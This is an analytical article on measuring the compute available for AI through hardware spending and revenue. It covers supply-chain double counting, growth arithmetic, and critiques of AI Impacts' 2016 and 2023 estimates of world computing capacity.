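# Computing hardware spending as a measure of the compute available for AI

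## Hardware spending, hardware revenue and computing power

Computing hardware spending is what final buyers pay for servers, chips, networking gear and similar equipment in a given period. People who forecast artificial intelligence use it, together with hardware companies' reported sales, to estimate how fast the computing power available to AI is growing. They would prefer to count the machines, but chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates those sales from financial reports, company statements and press coverage.

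Forecasters call this computing power compute, and many of their questions depend on how fast it grows. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of AI's progress so far to the scaling of compute. Regulators also use compute to decide which models their rules cover. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an agency enforcing such a rule needs some idea of how many models will exceed the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 in April 2025. Their forecast assumes a growth rate for all AI compute, which they based on two estimates: 6.3 times a year, from the record of past training runs, and 3.4 times a year, from a bottom-up analysis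 of chip supply and its allocation. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they describe as subjective, and arrived at about 4.1. Over four years, compute would grow about 130-fold at the lower rate and nearly 1,600-fold at the higher one.

Money is the obvious stand-in for computing power because listed companies publish accounts and market-research firms such as Gartner and IDC sell estimates for whole markets. Forecasters also use spending to check whether their projections are plausible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a hardware cost of about $200 billion for the leading AI supercomputer in 2030, then compares it with the spending that Microsoft ($80 billion) and Amazon's cloud division (more than $100 billion) had announced for 2025. In an early attempt to estimate the world's computing hardware, AI Impacts (2016) used both revenue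 and spending figures, remarking that revenue differs from spending but "is probably a reasonable proxy". How reasonable it is depends on what happens between the sale of a chip and its first use.

### Units of computing power

Compute can mean the number of operations that hardware can perform each second (capacity) or the total number it performs over a job such as training a model (use). The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, one chip would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations in a year, and 160 chips would reach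 the EU's threshold in the same time. Real workloads run below the peak, so a developer would need more chips or more time.

The rating applies to numbers stored in eight bits (FP8). Peak speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles, so the same chip performs roughly half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A capacity stated in FLOP/s without the number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two, sometimes more.

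Epoch AI expresses the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, leaving out the faster ratings that depend on skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. This unit is based only on a chip's rated speed, but memory and the links between chips also limit what a machine can do, especially in inference (running a finished model). In an estimate from November 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Someone forecasting the deployment of AI agents could therefore reasonably use a different measure of the same chip shipments than someone forecasting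 training runs.

Any of these units can measure a flow (the hardware buyers acquire in a period) or a stock (all the hardware still in service on a given date). Spending and revenue are flows, but the compute available to a developer at a given time comes from the stock.

### One chip through four sets of accounts

Nvidia designs the H100, pays other companies to fabricate, test and package it, and carries it as inventory at cost until a customer takes it. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company records revenue when control passes to the customer. Nvidia can therefore produce chips without earning revenue from them. In the first quarter of its fiscal year 2026, for example, it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments on the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

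The customer that takes control of a chip is often not the company that will use it. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, distributors and some cloud companies, and its indirect customers buy its products through them. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. In the *Segment Information* note to that year's accounts, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

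Suppose a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro buys eight H100s from Nvidia and mounts them in one machine with processors, memory and networking parts. Epoch AI cites 2023 estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of $195,000 for the eight chips and about $270,000 for the complete server, or about 38% more. If the server maker sells at that price, it books $270,000 of revenue, including the $195,000 that Nvidia has already booked for the chips. Adding the two companies' sales gives $465,000 of hardware revenue for a machine that cost its final buyer $270,000. Any total of the hardware industry's revenue risks this kind of double counting.

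The final buyer here is a cloud company. It records the $270,000 as capital expenditure (capex), investment in assets that last for years, and places the server on its balance sheet. The cost reduces its profits gradually, as depreciation. Nvidia spreads the cost of its own equipment evenly over two to seven years. On a five-year schedule, the server would add $54,000 a year to the cloud company's expenses. Capex therefore shows the whole purchase at once, while depreciation shows a fifth of it each year.

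A developer may not own any of the servers it trains its models on. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers are in the same position. The rent a developer pays is revenue for the cloud company and an operating expense for the developer, so Epoch AI reports AI companies' compute as a share of their operating expenses. Josh You, in an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Adding this rent to the cloud companies' capex would count the same machines twice, because the rent repays the cloud companies over time for hardware already included in their capex. The rent also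 covers electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit.

| Company | What it records for the eight-chip server | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue of about $195,000 | When the server maker takes control of the chips |
| Server maker | Revenue of about $270,000 | When the cloud company takes control of the server |
| Cloud company | Capex of about $270,000, then depreciation; rental revenue | At purchase, then over the years of service |
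| AI developer | Operating expense for rent | As it uses the capacity |

The table excludes contracts for future rent. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the multi-billion-dollar cloud commitments in it. Such a commitment becomes spending as the cloud company provides the service, on machines that it may not yet have bought.

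Other chips pass through fewer companies before reaching the buyer. Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which oversees their production. The sale appears in Broadcom's revenue and the purchase in Google's capex, but no independent server maker resells the chips, so there is no resale revenue to count as well. Some cloud companies buy directly from Nvidia and hire a firm to assemble the systems. The number of times a dollar of hardware is counted in published accounts therefore depends on the supply chain, and a shift from one supply chain to another changes total revenue without changing the number of chips.

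Hardware revenue may also be recorded at a different time from when the computing power becomes available. Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ended on 25 January 2026 and covers mostly calendar 2025. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had recognised no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter. Chips must also be installed after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, put the time between delivery and first income at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by the end of that year. The article adds that Nvidia may book its revenue even earlier when a server maker, rather than a cloud company, takes the chips.

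### From yearly spending to a stock of compute

To get from these flows to the compute in service, an analyst adds up past purchases and removes what owners have retired:

K(t) = Σ S(s) × a(s) × p(s) × r(t − s), summed over all years s up to t

K(t) is the stock of AI compute at the end of year t. S(s) is total hardware spending in year s, and a(s) is the AI share, the fraction of that spending that goes to AI hardware. Price-performance, p(s), is the capacity that a dollar bought in year s, and r(t − s) is the fraction of hardware still in service at age t − s. AI Impacts used a simpler version for computing of every kind, which left out the AI share and assumed a single price, the same spending every year, and a three-year life for every machine.

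AI Impacts pointed out an odd property of that version. For a given level of purchases this year, faster growth implies a smaller stock, because earlier purchases must have been smaller. If buyers acquire N units of compute this year and machines last three years, flat purchases give a stock of 3N. Purchases that double every year give N + N/2 + N/4, or 1.75N, and purchases that triple every year give 1.44N.

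Fast growth also makes the lifetime of chips matter less. If purchases are flat, a chip life of six years rather than three doubles the stock in use, but if purchases triple every year, it adds less than 4%. For similar reasons, Epoch AI does not explicitly deduct retired chips, though it thinks Nvidia's chips probably last three to six years. If growth slowed, leaving out retirements would no longer be a safe simplification.

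Annual hardware purchases and the stock of hardware in use grow at the same rate only when growth is steady and hardware lifetimes do not change. With purchases of 1, 2 and 4 units in successive years, and again a three-year life, the stock reaches 7 units. If purchases then stay at 4 units a year, the stock rises to 10 and then 12 before it levels off. The supply of compute can therefore keep growing for some years after hardware spending goes flat, even if chips do not improve.

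### The growth rule

For the flow of new AI compute, the sum drops out. New compute in a year is spending × AI share × price-performance, and its growth from one year to the next is the product of three growth factors:

growth in new AI compute = growth in spending × growth in AI share × growth in price-performance

New AI compute can grow much faster than total hardware spending. Suppose total spending rises from $1,000 billion to $1,100 billion from one year to the next, while the AI share goes from 10% to 20%. Spending on AI hardware then rises from $100 billion to $220 billion. If an H100e costs $25,000 in the first year and price-performance then improves 1.3 times, buyers get 4 million H100e in the first year and 11.44 million in the second. New AI compute has grown by a factor of 1.1 × 2 × 1.3 = 2.86, while total spending has grown by 10%. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors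 add up, the rise in total spending accounts for about a tenth of the growth in compute and the rise in the AI share for about two thirds.

If AI's share of hardware spending starts at 10%, it can double only three times, to 80%. Total spending is therefore most misleading as a measure of AI compute while AI is a small and fast-growing part of the market, and it becomes more reliable as AI hardware comes to dominate the total.

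Published forecasts use the rule in various forms. Kumar and Manning's 3.4 is the product of a 2.25-fold yearly increase in the stock of compute suitable for AI and a 1.5-fold increase in the share of that stock used for AI. The 2.25 matches AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, which projects 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The forecast splits the figure into 1.35 for more efficient chips and 1.65 for the production of more chips. Kumar and Manning reverse these two figures. The error doesn't change their product, but it would mislead anyone comparing the growth in chip numbers with a spending series.

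Epoch AI's article on frontier labs applies the rule to spending. Spending growth of about 70% a year and chips that become about 30% more cost-effective each year suggest "something like 2-3× growth in computing capacity". Multiplying the two gives growth of 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that new installed compute grew 2.7 times in 2025, when the hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres) raised their capex by 70%. This is about 1.2 times the growth that the multiplication gives. Chips may have improved faster than their historical trend, a larger part of capex may have gone to chips, or other buyers may have grown faster than the hyperscalers. The spending figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

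### When spending is a good proxy, and which errors matter

Analysts can use spending as a proxy for compute if they know the other terms of the rule or have reason to think those terms are stable. The AI share is the term most likely to change. Price-performance can also change even when list prices don't, because it depends on which chips people buy. In Epoch AI's table of chip sales, an H100 costs $25,000. An older A100 costs $12,000 and counts as 0.32 H100e, or about $38,000 per H100e. The H20 also costs $12,000 but counts as 0.15 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e. By this measure, a dollar spent on H20s buys less than a third of the compute it would buy if spent on H100s.

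The definition of the series also has to stay the same. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), hyperscalers' capex on AI will approach $700 billion in 2026, but some of that money goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. A series that begins with servers and later includes buildings will grow for reasons unrelated to compute. The analyst also needs to know how long it takes for chips to start operating after their sale is recorded. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were in operation if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

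A growth estimate can still be correct when one of these conditions fails. If an estimate is always c times the true figure, c cancels out of the ratio between years. For example, an analyst who treats the whole price of a server as the price of its chips overstates spending on chips by 38%, but the estimated growth rate is right as long as servers keep costing 38% more than their chips. This error in level distorts estimates of how much compute exists, but not of how fast it is growing.

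An error that changes over time distorts the estimated growth rate. Nvidia attributes part of the fall in its gross margin in fiscal 2026 to a move from eight-chip Hopper systems to complete Blackwell data-centre systems. If such a move raised the share of its revenue from things other than chips from 10% to 25% in a year when chip revenue doubled, total revenue would grow by a factor of 2.4. An analyst who divided total revenue by the price of a chip would then overstate the growth factor for chips by 20%. An overstatement of 10% a year compounds to 61% after five years, while an estimate that is wrong by a constant factor of two still gives the right growth rate.

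An error cancels out of a growth rate only if it is a constant proportion of the total, not a constant amount. If a series includes a constant $900 billion a year of ordinary computers and phones, and AI hardware doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion, the total grows by only 10%.

Delays between sale and installation can make sales figures overstate the installed stock of chips or misstate its growth. If the stock of sold chips triples every year and installation always takes three months, the installed stock also triples every year but is always smaller than the sold stock. If the delay shrinks from three months to almost nothing within a year, the installed stock grows nearly fourfold that year, while the sold stock still triples.

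## AI Impacts' 2016 estimate of the world's computing capacity

In February 2016 AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, published *Global computing capacity*, which estimated the total capacity of the world's computing hardware at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. AI Impacts has since added a notice that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. It refers readers to a later estimate that covers only graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs.

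### The calculation

AI Impacts put the world's hardware spending in 2015 at "very roughly" $300 billion to $1,500 billion. The cheapest computing it knew of came from GPUs, at about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s) in April 2015. If all the money bought computing at that price, the year's purchases were:

$300 billion ÷ $3 per GFLOP/s = 10^20 FLOP/s

$1,500 billion ÷ $3 per GFLOP/s = 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s

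With flat purchases and a three-year life, the stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts then considered four corrections. Purchases in earlier years were probably smaller, and much hardware is not the cheapest available, which would lower the estimate. But machines may last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen since April 2015, which would raise it. AI Impacts guessed that the net effect was a reduction, "probably by less than a factor of four". It applied the reduction only to the lower end of the range, which gave 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21.

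Finally, AI Impacts raised the lower end of its range using a count of the world's devices. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, had used such a count to estimate about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second for 2007. AI Impacts treated an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation and thought the world's hardware capacity was unlikely to have fallen since 2007, so it used this figure as the lower end. The upper end of the published range is the uncorrected 2015 spending calculation.

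### Where the spending range came from

AI Impacts does not derive the two ends of its spending range. The upper end, $1,500 billion, is 40% above the highest figure it cites for 2015, $1,075 billion. The lowest figure it cites is from Research and Markets, a company that sells market reports, which put computer hardware revenue at $193.2 billion in 2009, after growth of 5.4% a year since 2005. Six more years at that rate would give $265 billion in 2015, a little under the range's lower end of $300 billion.

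Most of the other figures came from Statista, a website that republishes statistics from many firms. AI Impacts found an expected $418 billion of computing hardware spending there for 2012, and a separate series that ran from $987 billion in 2013 to $1,075 billion in 2015. AI Impacts could not explain why spending would more than double from 2012 to 2013.

The apparent jump in hardware spending between 2012 and 2013 most likely reflects a change of firm and definition, because the later series includes phones and network equipment and the earlier one doesn't. The 2015 figure is IDC's, for "IT hardware", according to Statista's *Forecasted growth of worldwide information technology (IT) hardware spending* (2016). The 2012 figure is almost the same as Gartner's $420 billion for computer hardware, which appears in eWeek's *IT Spending on Pace to Surpass $3.6 Trillion in 2012*. Gartner counted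 telecom equipment separately, at $472 billion according to Dutch IT Leaders' *Worldwide IT Spending Figures Show Mixed Results for 2012*, and attributed that category's growth partly to mobile devices. Gartner's two categories add up to $892 billion, most of the way to IDC's figure for 2013.

Firms with broad definitions also disagree. Gartner (2016) estimated 2015 spending at $653 billion for devices (PCs, tablets, phones and printers) and $170 billion for data-centre systems. The total of $823 billion is 23% below IDC's for the same year. Gartner's growth rates imply that combined spending in its two categories fell by about 4% in 2015, while Statista reports 7% growth for IDC's categories. Estimates also differ in which buyers they cover. Forrester's *Global IT Purchases Will Decline In 2009* counts only purchases by businesses and governments, which excludes home computers.

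AI Impacts suspected that Statista's figures were "systematically high" because they included more kinds of hardware. Some of them do, but Statista doesn't apply a single definition of hardware that would make all its figures high. Statista's *Global hardware sector revenue development from 2006 to 2010* (2011) reproduces an estimate by the consultants Booz & Company of $1,227 billion for 2010, about three times the revenue in another Statista series for 2009. Comparing two Statista figures therefore requires tracing each to the firm that produced it and checking that firm's definition.

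The suspicion arose from comparing two figures for 2009, Statista's €296 billion and Research and Markets' $193.2 billion. Statista's figure probably belongs to a series by the consultancy IDATE DigiWorld, which Statista's *Revenue from IT equipment between 2005 and 2013, by world region* (2010) also draws on. Other evidence suggests that the Research and Markets figure was too low, rather than Statista's too high. Gartner forecast, as reported in Computerwoche, that PC shipments alone would be worth $217 billion in 2009, more than Research and Markets' total for all computer hardware. *Up and coming players in hardware space in 2010* (2010) cites another report sold by Research and Markets, which forecast a market of $307.7 billion in 2014 after growth of 4.4% a year. That implies about $248 billion in 2009.

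| Year | Amount | Firm behind the estimate | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $193 billion | Research and Markets (seller) | Computer hardware revenue |
| 2009 | $217 billion | Gartner | PC shipments alone |
| 2009 | €296 billion | Probably IDATE DigiWorld | IT equipment revenue |
| 2010 | $1,227 billion | Booz & Company | Hardware-sector revenue |
| 2012 | $420 billion | Gartner | Computer hardware spending |
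| 2015 | $823 billion | Gartner | Devices and data-centre systems |
| 2015 | $1,075 billion | IDC | IT hardware spending |

The fivefold range thus comes far more from disagreement about what counts as hardware than from uncertainty about how much people bought. Gartner and IDC still define their categories differently.

### The exchange-rate error

To compare the two figures for 2009, AI Impacts converted €296 billion to "around $320 billion". That implies a rate of about $1.08 per euro, which is close to the rate when AI Impacts was writing. But the average rate in 2009 was $1.3935, according to the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2010), so the correct conversion is $412 billion.

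AI Impacts described the Statista figure as around 50% above the Research and Markets one. The difference was 66% using AI Impacts' own currency conversion and is 113% at the 2009 exchange rate, which widens the gap from $127 billion to $219 billion. AI Impacts also noted that Statista showed the same €296 billion for 2007, which raises doubt about which year the figure is for. The year hardly matters for the conversion, because the 2007 rate of $1.3711 per euro gives $406 billion, close to the result at the 2009 rate.

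Statista's other euro figure, a forecast of €409 billion in revenue for 2016, has the same problem. AI Impacts converted it to $447 billion, although it thought the forecast dated from 2012. The euro averaged $1.2859 that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2016), which would make the forecast about $526 billion.

Neither correction changes the final estimate of computing capacity, because the range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion contains all these values. The corrections have a larger effect on growth. In euros, revenue rises by 38% between the 2009 figure and the 2016 forecast. AI Impacts' conversions give a rise of 40% in dollars. With the 2009 exchange rate for the first figure and the 2012 rate for the second, the rise is 28%, and with the 2015 rate for the second it is only 10%. A model of compute that used any of these growth rates would partly reflect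 changes in exchange rates.

Dollar series have this problem too, since the firms that compile them must convert purchases made in other currencies. Gartner recorded a $216 billion fall in the world's total IT spending in 2015, the largest it had seen, and blamed the strong dollar. The euro lost about 17% against the dollar that year. Forrester had similarly observed in 2009 that IT purchases grew much more weakly in dollars than in local currencies.

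### Revenue in place of spending

AI Impacts used revenue as a proxy for spending, and how well this works depends on where in the supply chain a firm measures revenue. In a later series, Statista's *PC market revenue Europe 2016-2026, by country*, revenue means what vendors receive at manufacturer prices, without value-added tax. If a shop adds 10% to that price and the tax is 20%, the buyer spends $132 for every $100 of revenue. Double counting can instead make total revenue exceed spending.

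The top of the range is five times the bottom, so an error of a third in either direction is comparatively small, and the proxy is good enough for AI Impacts' purpose. It would be less suitable for a narrower estimate, which would also need a price per GFLOP/s measured at the same stage of sale as the revenue. Dividing manufacturers' revenue by retail prices would underestimate the amount of hardware.

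### Whether all the money bought cheap computing

The assumption about price causes a larger error. AI Impacts applied the price of the cheapest GPUs to all hardware spending, including spending on screens, printers, phones and network switches. Some hardware, such as storage, performs almost no computation. IDC expected buyers to spend $46.5 billion on storage alone in 2016, according to Statista's *Forecast information technology (IT) storage spending worldwide from 2013 to 2019* (2016).

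Hilbert and López describe a more careful version of the method that other researchers had used for company servers. Those researchers also multiplied dollar amounts by performance per dollar, but they took performance from benchmark tests and assumed that companies bought the most efficient servers for their particular requirements. AI Impacts needed the stronger assumption that all hardware buyers wanted floating-point operations at the lowest price.

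Naik (2014), a set of research notes on the world's computing by Vipul Naik for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides figures for a rough test. Naik put the speed of a cutting-edge home computer at 1 to 100 GFLOP/s. If such a machine sold for $1,000, its owner paid $10 to $1,000 per GFLOP/s, or 3 to 300 times AI Impacts' price. Naik's range looks low for a computer with a separate graphics card, so the upper multiples are probably too high.

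The allowance of a factor of four covers only part of this. If the capacity bought each year had been growing by 25%, three years of purchases would equal 2.44 times the latest year's, rather than three times, accounting for a factor of 1.2. The rest of the allowance would cover an average price of about $10 per GFLOP/s, before any offset for longer hardware lives or falling prices. If a tenth of the money bought computing at $3 per GFLOP/s and the rest at $30, the stock would be less than a fifth of what AI Impacts calculated.

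The problem is worst at the top of the range. The $1,500 billion figure is plausible only under a broad definition of hardware, and the broader the definition, the smaller the share spent on GPU-like hardware. AI Impacts combined the widest definition with the lowest price and did not correct the result, so 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s is best read as an upper bound.

### Counting devices

Hilbert and López based their estimate on device counts rather than spending. They multiplied the number of devices of each type by the performance of one device and added up the results, using about 300 sources for computation. They counted general-purpose computers, whose users decide what to run, and application-specific computers, which do one job inside another machine. The first group consists of PCs, servers, game consoles, phones, supercomputers and pocket calculators. The second consists of signal processors,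 the microcontrollers found in everything from microwaves to cars, and GPUs, which in those years mostly drew images on screens.

The world's computing capacity in 2007 was 196 × 10^18 instructions per second. General-purpose computers supplied 3% of it, and GPUs had been the largest source since the mid-1990s. PCs had 66% of the general-purpose capacity and servers and mainframes had 3%, so the machines in the world's data centres supplied about a thousandth of the total. People used only 6–9% of the installed general-purpose capacity, counting just the hours when someone was working with the machines.

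From 1986 to 2007, general-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%. AI Impacts' total should be compared with the growth of both together, which works out at 81% a year. This combined growth sped up from 63% a year in 1986–1993 to 87% in 1993–2000 and 95% in 2000–2007.

Hilbert and López consider their list of general-purpose computers complete and their coverage of application-specific ones a limited sample. According to the second part of their article, they stopped at 2007 because it was the last year for which they had reliable global statistics. The number of instructions can also differ from the number of floating-point operations, most of all on GPUs, where one instruction may act on many numbers at once.

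### Naik's extrapolation and the check against world output

Naik extrapolated Hilbert and López's results to February 2014. He guessed that the world's computers were performing 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOP/s (10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s) and could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOP/s (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s) if they all ran at full capacity. He added that this would use a prohibitive amount of energy.

AI Impacts rejected the second range because the world could not have afforded that much hardware. At $3 per GFLOP/s and three years of service, capacity costs $1 per GFLOP/s per year. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s would therefore cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of a world output of $80 trillion, and 10^24 would cost 1,300% of it. Grace (2016) also calculated, in *Mysteries of global hardware*, that if hardware had tripled since Naik's estimate, the stock would be worth 40% to 4,000% of the world's wealth.

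Assuming the cheapest hardware seriously weakens the main calculation, but it strengthens this check because more expensive hardware would make Naik's range cost even more. The check does much less to confirm AI Impacts' own estimate, whose cost comes to 0.3% to 1.9% of world output. The upper percentage is the assumed $1,500 billion divided by $80 trillion.

Naik's range may have been so high because of a misreading. He took Hilbert and López's original 2007 figure for general-purpose computers, 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, as what those machines actually computed. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) defines their measure of computation as "maximum installed capacity", so scaling the figure up to allow for idle machines would count the idle capacity twice. Naik does not show his arithmetic, but his second range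 is exactly 100 times his first, and he quotes a claim that people use only 0.1–1% of the capacity of home computers.

His other inputs support this explanation. Naik estimated that general-purpose capacity had grown 15 to 50 times since 2007. Multiplying 6.4 × 10^18 by that growth and dividing by the 3% share gives a total of 3 to 11 zettaFLOP/s, which is near the top of his range for computation performed and mostly below his range for full capacity. If his range for computation performed is really the installed capacity, it contains AI Impacts' entire estimate, and most of the conflict between the two disappears.

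### Slow growth after 2007

The correction explains only part of the apparent slowdown. AI Impacts' final range is 1 to 7.5 times the 2007 count, which implies growth of 0% to 25% a year over nine years. (Counting eight years, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2015, raises the upper figure to 29%.) AI Impacts found such a sharp slowdown surprising. It suggested that the price of computing might have been falling more slowly or that people might have cut their spending, but left the question open.

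AI Impacts' spending method gave a lower end below the 2007 count, so AI Impacts raised it to equal that count. The 0% growth figure results from this adjustment and is not a finding.

The 25% figure depends on two prices. To check that the world could have afforded the hardware counted for 2007, AI Impacts used a price of $5 per billion instructions per second, from work by Muehlhauser and Rieber, and found that the hardware would have been worth $1 trillion, or 1.5% of output. For 2015 it used $3 per billion FLOP/s. These prices imply that price-performance improved only 1.67-fold in eight years, or about 7% a year. The top of the 2015 range corresponds to hardware worth $4.5 trillion, which is three years of purchases at $1,500 billion a year. Multiplying the 4.5-fold rise in value by the 1.67-fold improvement in price-performance gives the full 7.5-fold growth in capacity that AI Impacts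 found. With prices falling this slowly, the value of the world's hardware would have had to rise by 70% a year for capacity to keep growing at 81%.

Assuming a faster fall in prices does not justify the old growth rate. If the price had halved every two years on its way to $3, it would have been $48 in 2007, and the hardware that Hilbert and López counted would have been worth $9.6 trillion. Over a three-year life, that is $3.2 trillion a year, about eight times the €296 billion that Statista showed for 2007. Either the price of computing fell slowly, or the 2007 count is too high when read as FLOP/s. AI Impacts said that Hilbert and López might have overestimated.

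The 2007 and 2015 figures also differ in coverage. The 2007 count includes the microcontrollers in cars and kitchen appliances, but the 2015 estimate is based on computer hardware spending, which leaves them out. This lowers the estimated growth rate. If the spending method captured a tenth of what a device count would have found in 2015, correcting for this would raise the growth rate from 25% to 62%, close to the old rate for general-purpose computers. The cheapest-hardware assumption has the opposite effect because it overstates the 2015 stock.

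A fairer test would count devices at both the start and end of the period. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' estimate tried this for November 2021, assuming 4 billion personal computers at roughly 3 teraFLOP/s each, but wrote 3 teraFLOP/s as 3 × 10^9 instead of 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which made the total a thousand times too small. The corrected total for personal computers is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, 60 times the 2007 count, which implies growth of 34% a year over 14 years. The assumed speed is generous if the 4 billion include phones, and a lower speed would reduce the growth further. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that growth did slow after 2007, unless the 2007 count was too high. The 0–25% figure comes mostly from combining two incompatible methods, so it is not a reliable measure of the slowdown.

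Even a correct figure for the world's hardware would have been a poor measure of the compute available for AI. In 2007, most of the counted capacity was in graphics chips that drew images on people's screens. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

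## The 2023 estimate from GPU market-size reports

In April 2023 AI Impacts made another estimate, this time counting only GPUs and Google's TPUs, the chips behind most large AI models. *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) puts the total at 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, within a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21. This count leaves out the screens, printers and network switches that were a problem in the 2016 estimate, but it still includes GPUs bought for games and the small ones inside phones and laptops.

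### The calculation

For each year, AI Impacts multiplied the money spent on GPUs by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought and by the fraction of that year's GPUs still working, then added up the yearly results. This is the formula for the stock of compute without the AI share.

The spending figures came from six market reports covering 2017 to 2022, by firms such as Global Market Insights and Allied Market Research. AI Impacts fitted curves to these figures to estimate spending in other years. For FLOP/s per dollar, it used a trend that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had found in 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, an improvement of about 33% a year. AI Impacts had little evidence on GPU lifetimes and called its assumptions about them "highly speculative".

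TPUs required a different method because Google doesn't publish how many it has. Google had announced a capacity of 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s for its data centre in Oklahoma. The lower bound includes only that site, and the upper bound assumes that all seven sites where Google rents out TPUs have the same capacity. For the best guess, AI Impacts assumed that every site had the same number of chips but allowed for older versions, which are two to six times slower. The estimate excludes TPUs that Google keeps for itself at other sites, so even the upper bound may be too low.

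| | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market before 2017 | Exponential growth | Slow linear growth | Constant from 2010 |
| GPU market in 2023 | Same as 2022 | Continued linear growth | Exponential growth |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for GPUs used in machine learning | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| GPU lifetime | Mean 3 years | Mean 6 years | All GPUs since 2010 still work |
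| GPUs, FLOP/s | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| TPUs, FLOP/s | 0.009 × 10^21 | 0.029 × 10^21 | 0.063 × 10^21 |

Both finite lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

The TPU figures are in bf16, a 16-bit format. AI Impacts added them to 32-bit GPU figures because the two formats cover the same range of numbers. The shared range doesn't make the speeds comparable, since a chip usually performs about twice as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. The error has little effect on the total because TPUs make up less than 1% of it.

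As a check, AI Impacts calculated that training PaLM, a large Google language model, used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity for 64 days, which it found plausible. This is a weak test because the lower bound on capacity gives 0.03% and the upper bound 0.006%, and either would have seemed just as plausible.

### Which assumptions set the range

The estimate can be roughly reconstructed from two market reports. *Graphic Processing Unit (GPU) Market* (Rake and Prasad 2020), the Allied report that AI Impacts used, puts the GPU market at $19.75 billion in 2019. Global Market Insights' *Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) Market* puts it at more than $40 billion in 2022. Spending therefore grew by about 27% a year. If price-performance improved by 33% a year, the capacity bought each year grew by about 68% annually.

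At that rate, cutting the mean lifetime from six years to three lowers the stock by only 18%, and assuming every GPU survives raises it by 5%. These changes are too small to explain AI Impacts' range for GPUs, which runs from 65% below its best guess to 95% above. The different curves for the early market can't explain the range either, since GPUs bought before 2017 make up about 1% of the best-guess stock. The treatment of 2023 affects only the latest purchases.

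Both bounds must therefore depend on price-performance. The upper bound uses the GPUs with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month. Their price-performance doubled every 2.95 years, more slowly than that of GPUs in general, but its level is higher because they were selected for it. The lower bound uses a line fitted to just 26 GPU models common in machine learning. These improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, although Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

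The range does not include uncertainty about the market figures. AI Impacts extended these figures in three ways, but all three estimates start from the same reports. If the reports overstate the market by 50%, all three estimates are 50% too high.

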